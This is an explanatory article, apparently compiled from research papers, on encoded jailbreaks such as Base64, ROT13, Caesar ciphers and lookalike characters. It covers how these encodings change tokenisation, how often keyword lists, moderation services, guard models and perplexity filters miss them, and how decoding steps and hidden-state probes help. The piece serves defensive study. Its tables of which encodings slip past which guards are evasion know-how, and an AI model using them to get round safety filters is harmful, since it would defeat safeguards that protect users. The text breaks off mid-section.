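# Encoded jailbreaks: why text filters miss them and what a model's hidden states reveal

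## What is an encoded jailbreak, and how does a language model read text?

An encoded jailbreak is a harmful request to a language model, written in a code such as Base64 or a letter cipher. The code changes the characters but keeps the content, so anyone who knows the code can recover the original request. The sender hopes that safeguards that would stop the plain request won't stop the coded one, and that the model will still understand and answer it. This sometimes works, but sometimes the model can't read the code, or reads it and refuses anyway.

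### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous, uneven collection of internet pages, and it absorbs much of their content, including harmful knowledge and odd formats. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers. In the pipeline described in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), people next compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that score well. Safety training is the part of training after pretraining that teaches the model to respond to requests the developer disallows with a refusal, in which it declines to help.

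NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a definition that is easier to test. If a prompt P asks for something the model should refuse, a jailbreak is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by sending a modified prompt P′ instead. In the paper's set-up, the attacker has only a chat window, with no access to the model's internals or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Wei and colleagues sorted each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or "unclear", which covers responses where the model had not understood P′.

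Their paper was the first systematic account of why such attacks work, and it treated Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak as members of one large family of obfuscations. In its Base64 attack, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear, compared with none from the newer and larger GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected mainly by its inability to read the encoded text. Later surveys kept the category. For example, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) included Base64 among 17 attack methods tested against eight models.

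According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on the input and output, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. The success rate varies greatly between products. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards against weapons development and cyberattacks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some systems resisted the widely available jailbreaks it tried, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

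### Base64 and the other encodings

Base64 is a piece of internet plumbing. Some systems can carry only plain ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation), and Base64 lets people send any data through them. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, gives the standard procedure. A computer stores each unaccented letter as one byte, which is eight bits. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, joins them into a run of 24 bits, cuts the run into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters: the capital letters for 0 to 25, the small letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, then "+" and "/". For the word "cat", the steps are these:

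```
letters         c         a         t
bytes           01100011  01100001  01110100
groups of six   011000  110110  000101  110100
values          24      54      5       52
characters      Y       2       F       0
```

So "cat" becomes Y2F0. When the text does not divide evenly into groups of three, the encoder pads the last group with zero bits and marks the shortfall with one or two equals signs, so "ca" becomes Y2E= and "cats" becomes Y2F0cw==. The output is about a third longer than the input.

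A word has no fixed encoded form because the cuts between groups of six bits mostly fall inside letters. For example, "cat" becomes Y2F0, but with a single space in front it becomes IGNhdA==, which shares no characters with Y2F0.

Josefsson warns that the encoding hides information from view but does not keep it confidential, and recalls people who pasted their own passwords into public reports because they thought the encoding protected them. Encoded text also has a characteristic distribution of characters, which makes it fairly easy to spot.

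The other encodings are simpler. ROT13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png", and applying it again restores the original. A substitution cipher replaces each letter according to a fixed table, and ROT13 is one of roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables for the English alphabet. Leetspeak swaps letters for digits and symbols that resemble them, as in "c4t". Lookalike characters, or homoglyphs, come from other scripts. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but software stores the Cyrillic letter as character number 1072 and the Latin letter as number 97. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, can sit between the letters of a word without changing how it looks on a screen.

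Some of these codes hide text from people, while others hide it only from software. A human moderator can't read Base64 or ROT13 without a decoder, but reads "c4t" easily and doesn't notice when a Cyrillic letter replaces the "a" in "cat". A program that searches for the exact string "cat" misses both spellings. In one attack NIST describes, an attacker's hidden instruction makes a model replace characters in a retrieved text with lookalikes, which causes the software calls that depend on the text to fail.

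Published taxonomies group these methods differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) separates "surface obfuscation", which people can still read, from "linguistic encoding" such as Base64, though it lists lookalikes under both. NIST classes ROT13 and leetspeak as "character transformation" and Base64 as "special encoding". For a study of detection, who can still read the text matters more than which operation produced it. If a person can read it, a filter may need only a cleaning step that maps each lookalike to its ordinary letter, whereas undoing a cipher requires knowing or guessing which cipher was used.

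### From characters to hidden states

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write an answer, the system picks one piece, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

A language model always starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words mostly get one token each, often with the preceding space attached. Text that was rarer in training is split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

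*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models. The model looks up each token's row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. At this point, the vector for "thanks" is the same whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

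The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For the position of "for", it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and adds up transformed versions of their vectors in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to what was already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the update in one line, here in simplified notation:

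h′ = h + a + f

where h is the vector before the layer, a the contribution from attention, f the contribution from the feed-forward part, and h′ the vector after the layer. A vector of this kind, the value at one token position after a given layer, is a hidden state; *VISIT* (2023), a study that visualises the flow of information through transformers, uses the term in the same sense.

Hidden states are large. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 hidden states containing about 2.6 million numbers in total.

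After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by another large table, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens applies this final step to hidden states from earlier layers. Only the final position matters for the prediction. Researchers also often look for meaning there because, as *Language-Switching Triggers* points out, it is the only position with access to the entire input. Attention runs backwards only, so the hidden state at "long" can contain nothing about "thanks", which comes later.

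The embedding table supplies a vector for each fragment of the string Y2F0, and those vectors may have nothing to do with cats. Any information about cats that appears in the hidden states must come from the layers, which combine fragments from several positions. The layers can't have the whole word until its last fragment has arrived. This is why researchers who want to know whether a model has decoded something look in the middle layers, at late positions.

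### Probes, error rates and AUROC

Nobody can read 4,096 numbers by eye. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. In its commonest, linear form it is

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Computing w · h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the probe had w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w · h is 2.5, adding b gives 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

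To train a harmfulness probe, a researcher runs labelled harmful and benign texts through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful texts and low for the others. This doesn't change the model. If the probe works on new texts, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label. That doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that the information is about harm. For example, if every encoded text in the training set were harmful, a probe could score perfectly by learning to recognize encoded text.

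A probe gives each request a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a request counts as harmful. Suppose four harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four harmful requests, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five benign requests, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags all four harmful requests, but also two of the benign ones.

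AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The nine requests make 20 harmful–benign pairs, and the harmful request has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

The figure can make a detector look better than it is. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means almost 10,000 false alarms, or about ten for every harmful request. The true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate is therefore often a better guide to how useful a detector would be in practice.

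### Three separate questions about an encoded request

A detector or an experiment might establish three things that are easy to confuse: that a text is recognisably encoded, that the model has decoded it, and that the model represents the decoded content as harmful.

Software outside the protected model can recognise an encoding. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) treats a text as Base64 if it is long enough and a large enough share of its characters belongs to the Base64 alphabet. It then tries to decode the text and passes on the result. Ordinary English letters also belong to that alphabet, so the detector relies heavily on the trial decoding to distinguish Base64 from plain text. This step handles only Base64, and a positive result is not evidence of bad intent, since programmers paste Base64 into chat windows for many routine reasons.

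Whether a model decodes the text depends on the model and the encoding. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open-weight models tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not decode Base64 either, so the researchers left it out of the Base64 test. They were right to exclude it, because a model that cannot read a request will not give a harmful answer to it, and that could be mistaken for safety.

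Attack success rates alone don't show how well a model reads encoded requests. In a study by Giarrusso and colleagues, 48 students attacked a 7-billion-parameter Italian model. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, the lowest rate of the seven families of technique. The model may have been good at refusing these requests or bad at reading them.

Even a model that has decoded a request may not represent it as harmful. Its hidden states could contain the topic and the individual words but lack whatever leads to a refusal when the same request arrives in plain English. Testing for this requires harmful and benign requests in the same encoding. For example, a bread recipe in Base64 is harmless, but it is recognisably encoded and a capable model will decode it. If a probe scores the recipe as high as a dangerous request in Base64, it is detecting the encoding rather than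 harm.

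## How does an encoding change the tokens, and why do text filters miss it?

Many safety filters judge a request without running the protected model. They use the request's characters, its tokens, or an embedding of the whole text that a separate, smaller model computes. These filters are surface detectors because they don't use the protected model's hidden states. An encoding changes the characters and therefore the tokens, but a filter can undo some encodings much more easily than others.

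### How a tokeniser splits encoded text

Most leading models use tokens built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025). BPE starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of training text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

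Suppose the sample contains only the words "cat", "hat" and "that". The pair "a" and "t" occurs three times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "at". The most common pair is now "h" and "at", which occurs twice, so the second merge creates "hat". After these two merges, "hat" is one token and "cat" is two. In ROT13, "hat" becomes "ung", which takes three tokens because neither merge applies.

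The same thing happens with real vocabularies, which hold 100,000 tokens or more. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech through GPT-4o's tokeniser. The plain English takes 128 tokens. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and with a shift of three, the same passage takes 294 tokens. The average token length falls from 4.8 characters to 2.1. Many of these fragments appear in the model's training data as parts of names, code or other languages, but rarely in this order.

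Characters from other scripts can split even further. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, where an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. Most current tokenisers apply BPE to these bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that if the training sample held too little Devanagari for BPE to learn the right merges, each letter becomes three tokens that mean nothing on their own.

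### What happens to one word

Base64 causes an extra problem for any software that looks for a particular word, because a word has no fixed encoded form. It can start at any of three positions within the encoder's groups of three bytes, so "cat" has three forms:

```
text       Base64       part that depends on "cat" alone
"cat"      Y2F0         Y2F0
" cat"     IGNhdA==     Nhd
"a cat"    YSBjYXQ=     jYX
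```

In the second and third rows, the characters on either side of the fixed part mix bits of "cat" with bits of the neighboring text. The fixed parts also appear when longer texts are encoded. For example, the encoding of "My cat" contains Y2F0, and the encoding of "the cat" contains Nhd.

Software can therefore search Base64 for a word without decoding it, by looking for three strings instead of one. This works badly for short words, because a given string of three characters appears by chance about once in every 262,000 positions of random Base64, often enough to cause false alarms in large files. Capital letters also change the result, since "Cat" gives Q2F0. Tokenisation adds more variation, because the tokeniser splits the string according to its learned merges, and these splits need not match the encoder's groups of four characters.

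ROT13 is much more regular. The word "cat" becomes "png" wherever it appears, and spaces, punctuation and word lengths stay the same. A filter could include "png" in its list of forbidden words, but it would then flag every mention of the image format.

When letters are replaced with lookalikes, a person sees no change. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced 21 Latin letters, ten small and eleven capital, with Cyrillic ones. Their table has no substitute for the small "t", so "cat" becomes two Cyrillic letters and one Latin one. It still has three characters, but it takes five bytes instead of three, and the tokenizer's usual merges no longer apply. Across their prompts, the number of tokens per character rose about fourfold. The Caesar cipher in the King example, which no one can read at sight, raised it only 2.3-fold.

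### Keyword lists

A keyword list matches exact strings of characters, and all of these encodings replace those strings with others. Adding the encoded spellings to the list is practical for ROT13, awkward for Base64 and unworkable for lookalikes. For example, all five letters of "peace" have a Cyrillic lookalike in the table above, so the word has 32 spellings that look identical.

Restoring the ordinary letters and deleting invisible characters before filtering works much better, because the original list then applies again. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner caught instructions disguised with Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, zero-width characters, and fullwidth letters, which are wide versions of the Latin letters made for use alongside Chinese and Japanese. The scanner missed Base64 and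 URL encoding, which writes characters as percent signs followed by numbers, because it did not decode them.

### Embedding classifiers and moderation models

An embedding classifier relies on a request's meaning instead of its spelling. A small language model converts the whole request to one vector, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses that vector to predict whether the request is harmful or benign. This handles synonyms and rephrasing well, but it fails on a code that the small model cannot read, because the vector then reflects little of the request's meaning.

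Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Reflex-Guard*. Their filter uses an embedding model with 33 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chat model has. It averages all the token vectors into one vector of 384 numbers. A classifier trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts gives each vector a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.25 or more. The best classifier caught 95.9% of unencoded harmful prompts (its recall).

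They then tried 100 harmful prompts in Base64. Without decoding, the filter caught 7 of them, with an average score of 0.09. When a preliminary step decoded the Base64, the filter caught all 100, with an average score of 0.63. The classifier and its threshold were the same both times, so the difference came from how well the embedding model could process the text.

Ahmed and colleagues did not include any harmless Base64 in their test, so we don't know how often the filter would block it. As stated, their rule for detecting Base64 is also so loose that any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet match, including the English word "with". The false-alarm figures are hard to trust because they conflict. The best classifier's precision of 95.2% implies more than 100 false alarms among the 2,000 benign test prompts, but the paper also reports that no benign prompt scored above 0.027,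 which would mean there were none.

Lookalike characters can also make a trained classifier fail. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on the language model RoBERTa. Like a classifier trained to find harmful text, the detector depends on learned token patterns. With 5% of the characters replaced, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the AI-written samples. With 20% replaced, its detection rate fell from 100% to 59%, and replacing more characters made almost no further difference. The paper attributes the drop to swaps that turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, about which the detector has learned nothing.

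Moderation models are classifiers that score text for categories such as violence or hate, and companies often offer them as an online service. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, tested OpenAI's moderation model on 1,879 unsafe prompts, both in their original form and rewritten with each of ten jailbreak methods. It flagged 76.6% of the originals and 39.2% of the rewritten prompts. It flagged about 1% of the Base64 versions, based on the margins the paper reports. They could not run the same comparison for Google's Perspective API, because it treated the encoded prompts as text in an unsupported language and did not score them.

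### Guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label requests as safe or unsafe. It could in principle decode a cipher before judging the content, but most guards are small. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, caught 81.6% of the unsafe prompts in plain text in the same tests, 4.8% of those in a Caesar cipher and 2.6% of those in Base64.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the research institute Allen AI, on 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching topics. Each request appeared in plain text and in 19 encodings, preceded by a line naming the encoding. They report results for many encodings separately, and the table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard blocked.

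| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Lookalike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Fullwidth letters | 85 | 0 |
| Zero-width characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Accent-like marks added to letters | 79 | 25 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |

The guards worked best on text that a person can still read, although WildGuard missed every request in fullwidth letters. Neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100 in any of the study's twelve ciphers and similar codes.

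Lookalikes increase the number of tokens far more than a Caesar cipher does, yet both guards blocked most requests in lookalikes and almost none in a Caesar cipher, so extra tokens are not what defeats a guard. A guard seems to fail when its underlying model has not learned to undo the code. Llama Guard 3 derives from Llama-3.1-8B, which decoded no requests in 12 of the 19 encodings. WildGuard's base model decoded none in 14.

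A guard can score well on harmful requests partly because it blocks too much. In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 23 of the 100 benign requests and WildGuard blocked 45. When the requests were written in lookalikes, Llama Guard 3 blocked 39 and WildGuard blocked 23. Llama Guard 3's score of 92 is therefore partly due to blocking more requests in general, while WildGuard blocked fewer harmful and benign requests. Both guards let all 100 harmful Base64 requests through, so neither simply blocks whatever looks encoded.

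A guard that passes a harmful request may have failed to decode it, or may have decoded it and returned "safe" anyway. More training on verdicts can correct the second failure, but it won't help a guard that can't decode the text. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the guards' hidden states for plain text and applied it to the encoded requests. With zero-width characters, the probe found signs of harmful content in about 8 of 100 requests that Llama Guard 3 nevertheless passed, and in about 7 for WildGuard. The probe gave no reliable reading for the ciphers, so the researchers count those cases as unmeasured. They also did not test whether the guards use the information the probe detected.

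Guards can also miss unfamiliar requests in plain English. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from published collections but 33.8% of the new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or business. Young suspects that the guards' training data included published prompts. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, so not every guard has this weakness. Still, a high score on a public benchmark is poor evidence that a guard will handle an unfamiliar encoding.

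### Filters for unusual text

Some filters look for text that is unlike ordinary language, and so need no examples of harm. The usual measure is perplexity, which captures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave token i based on the tokens before it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely options at every step. Gibberish usually has a higher perplexity than fluent prose, so the filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

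Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 106, which at most 1% of a sample of safe prompts exceeded. The filter caught 28.7% of the jailbreak prompts across their ten methods, fewer than OpenAI's moderation service or Llama Guard 3. One reason is that many jailbreaks are ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several defences, tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluently written attacks, 346 of which had succeeded. That filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

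When Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity with three small models, the scores of plain and encoded prompts overlapped too much to separate the two clearly, even though encoded text looks unusual. A code can be strange as a whole and still be fairly predictable from one character to the next. In text written as binary digits, every digit is a 0 or a 1, so a model that has picked up the pattern has only two options at each step, and the perplexity is about 2. A model that read Base64 one character at a time and gave each of the 64 possible characters equal probability would have a perplexity of 64. Both figures are below the threshold of 106.

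One proposed alternative is to count characters per token. The system has to tokenise the request anyway, so this adds almost no computation. The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, leetspeak and reversed text. Texts below a threshold counted as encoded, and the best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser. This sorted more than 99% of the texts correctly with all four tokenisers tested. It worked on passages as short as about three tokens, so a filter can slide a small window along a message and find an encoded passage inside ordinary prose.

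That is an impressive result for such a simple rule, but the rule detects format rather than intent. Access keys, security certificates, and images embedded in a web page's source also have few characters per token. A random key in Base64 is particularly hard to distinguish from an attack because it contains no words and looks at least as encoded as any attack.

The experiment did not measure how often this would cause false alarms, since its plain texts were all English prompts from seven public datasets. Computer code is probably nearer to the threshold. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that single-byte tokens, which here are single characters, made up 18% of the tokens in English web text, 31% in code and 36% in mathematics. Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token in the tokenisers that Zychlinski and Kainan tested. The researchers solved this by adding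 an older tokeniser, GPT-2's, which splits such scripts in a recognisable way, but that doesn't help with code.

Since attacks are rare, a filter that blocked every encoded-looking request could well stop far more legitimate requests than attacks. A milder response is to remove only the encoded part. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes a defence that treats high perplexity as a possible sign of encoding and also deletes Base64 from prompts before the model receives them. But a user who pastes a Base64 string and asks what it contains would get no useful answer. A better use for a format detector is to find the passages that need decoding.

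### Decoding before filtering

A filter that decodes a request first can go back to judging plain text, which is what it does best. DecipherGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built, puts such a step in front of Llama Guard 3:

1. It tries to decode the input as Base64. If that works, the result goes to the guard.
2. If not, it identifies the language. If the text is in Zulu, a translation service turns it into English, because translation into less common languages is another known way past guards.
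3. Otherwise, it tries every possible shift of the alphabet, runs the language detector on each result, and keeps the one that is English.

Shifting each letter of "gur png fng" by 13 places in the alphabet, for example, gives "the cat sat". The input is not valid Base64, Zulu or English.

The complete system caught 98.7% of the harmful Base64 prompts, up from 2.6% for Llama Guard 3 alone. The rate rose from 4.8% to 84.9% for the Caesar cipher and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu. Decoding adds about 38 milliseconds to a check that takes 333, and nearly all of that time is spent running the language detector for each shift of the alphabet. Decoding Base64 takes only 0.2 milliseconds.

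Decoding does not fully explain these figures. DecipherGuard also uses a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on 940 jailbreak prompts covering all ten methods, all labelled unsafe. With this fine-tuning and no decoding, the guard caught 92.3% of the prompts across the ten methods. Even if it caught every prompt from the seven methods that involve no cipher or translation, it must have caught at least 74% of the Base64, Caesar and Zulu prompts on average. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, the model the guard is built on, cannot decode Base64. The fine-tuned guard had probably learned to treat encoded text as unsafe whatever its content. The experiment could not have shown this, because its 2,000 safe prompts were all ordinary English instructions.

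Even without the fine-tuning, decoding raised the average catch rate over the ten methods from 57.7% to 76.2%. If the whole gain came from the Base64, Caesar and Zulu prompts, as one would expect, it averages about 62 percentage points for each of them. Together with the jump from 7 to 100 in the Reflex-Guard test, this is good evidence that decoding works when the filter has a decoder for the encoding used.

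The procedure can miss even the codes on its list, because it treats the input as a single block. A mostly English message with one encoded passage is not valid Base64 as a whole, and the language detector will probably accept it as English without any shift. The passage then reaches the guard still encoded. A sliding window like the one Zychlinski and Kainan propose could find the passage and send it to the decoder.

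An attacker can also stack encodings. Encoding "cat" in Base64 twice gives WTJGMA==, and decoding that once gives Y2F0, which is still encoded. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* recommends running every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result after each round, but its experiments did not cover stacked encodings. Each extra decoder or round is another chance to turn innocent text into nonsense, so it is safer for a filter to check the original as well as every decoded version.

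The bigger problem is that there is no limit to the number of possible encodings. DecipherGuard's three steps cover Base64, Zulu and the 25 shifts of the alphabet, which include ROT13, but not hexadecimal, Morse code or a newly invented letter table. Developers can add the standard codes one by one, and a program can often solve a simple letter substitution from letter frequencies if the text is long enough. But people can invent codes faster than developers can add decoders, and a code missing from the filter's list is harmless only if the protected model can't read it either.

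## Can the model itself read the encoded text?

A model can't represent the meaning of a request it hasn't decoded, so anyone looking for harmful intent in its hidden states first needs to check that the model can read the encoding. Whether it can depends on the model, the encoding, and how much the model is allowed to write before it answers.

### Two ways to decode

One way for a model to decode "png", the ROT13 form of "cat", is in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). The hidden states at the end of the prompt then reflect the meaning "cat" before the model writes anything. All the decoding has to fit into a fixed number of layers.

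The other way is to write out the working, for example that p becomes c, n becomes a and g becomes t, so the word is "cat". Every letter the model writes becomes part of its input for the next run, so each run has to do only one small step. Writing the plain text directly, without any working, falls between the two, because the model has to decode each word in its hidden states but can use the words it has already written to help guess the next.

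Where a detector should look depends on how the model decodes the text. A probe can search for the meaning before the answer starts if the model decodes in a single pass. But if the model decodes the text only by writing it out, the hidden states over the prompt may contain little of the meaning, and the evidence appears later, in the model's output.

Transformers can learn to decode unfamiliar ciphers without writing out intermediate steps. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes one trained on more than 250,000 prompts, each using a new random letter substitution. The prompts alternated encoded letters with their originals, and the model learned to work out each substitution from these pairs. It did slightly better than a standard attack based on letter frequencies, and it could often decode letters that had not yet appeared in the prompt. But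 that model was trained only for this task, while a general chat model has mostly seen the ciphers that people use on the internet.

### Common ciphers and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of whether models can read encoded text in *Embers of Autoregression*. They encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts of the alphabet and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt always named the shift and gave one example.

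GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13 (ROT13). It decoded less than 3% at any other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the ROT13 sentences and none at the other shifts.

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the three most common in C4, a large collection of web pages. Tutorials often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar is said to have used 3, and forum users hide spoilers with ROT13. A general method for shifting letters by one and three places would also work for two, so GPT-4 evidently had no such method that it could apply without written working. Tokenisation doesn't explain the failure, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

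The content of the message mattered too. With ROT13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The cipher was the same, and a decoder that simply followed the rule would do equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(text | code) ∝ P(code | text) · P(text)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text fits the code, and the second measures how probable the text is regardless of the code. A perfect decoder gives every wrong candidate a first factor of zero, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives several candidates a nonzero first factor, so it may choose one because it is more probable as text.

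Suppose the encoded text contains "pbqr", which is ROT13 for "code". If the model's decoding is uncertain, it might give "code" a fit of 0.9 and "come" a fit of 0.1. If "come" is also 50 times as probable as "code" at that point in the sentence, "come" scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 and "code" scores 0.9, so the model writes "come".

When a model can hardly use the code, the second factor determines nearly all of its output. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent and has roughly the right structure, but it keeps little of the original content. A fluent translation therefore doesn't prove that the model read the message.

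### Decoding step by step

In a follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested whether GPT-4 decodes text better when it writes out its steps, known as chain-of-thought. They gave it single seven-letter strings under all 25 shifts. Without written steps, it scored zero on most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

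The effects of probability and frequency remained. With ROT13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words and 26% of nonsense strings. Accuracy also fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered as it approached 25. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4 moved through the alphabet one place at a time in the shorter direction, taking min(n, 26 − n) steps for a shift of n, with some chance of error at each step. A shift of 13 should then be the hardest, but accuracy jumped there, presumably because GPT-4 had seen so much ROT13 in training.

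Prabhakar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 needed the letters themselves or only the extra runs through its layers. They had it write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and in a second version told it to work out each letter silently before writing the asterisk. Both times accuracy fell back to roughly what it was when GPT-4 wrote out no working, which indicates that it needed the decoded letters in its input.

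Even so, the answer did not depend entirely on the letters the model wrote out. For common words in ROT13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its working but still gave the right word in 55 cases out of 100. Both the working and the word were right in only 15. With a shift of 4, it gave the right word despite faulty working in 34 cases. The researchers suggest that for ROT13 the model had also memorised a direct mapping from encoded words to plain ones. Someone who reads only the working can therefore underestimate what a model has decoded.

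OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* that it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It decoded probable sentences about as well with the rarer shift of 12 as with ROT13, but used far more reasoning tokens for the shift of 12. It still decoded improbable sentences better with ROT13.

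Most models of that period still failed on ciphers with more complicated rules. According to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), the benchmark CipherBank tested 18 models on 2,358 problems with nine classical ciphers, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45%. Models solved 60–80% of the problems in ROT13 and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. Most scored below 2% on the Vigenère cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter according to a keyword.

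Translating a cipher is also easier than reasoning in one. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13, because prompting did not get any of the open-weight models tested to do this coherently. This suggests that a model that has to think about an encoded question will usually translate it first and then reason in ordinary language. If so, an encoded request would often appear in plain words in the model's reasoning.

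### When a failure to read looks like safety

Small models often can't decode the text by either route. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) aims to distinguish such failures from safe behaviour. The study uses 300 harmful requests in six categories, such as cybercrime and harassment, with each request written in plain text and in six altered forms. Five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered every version once, giving 10,500 responses.

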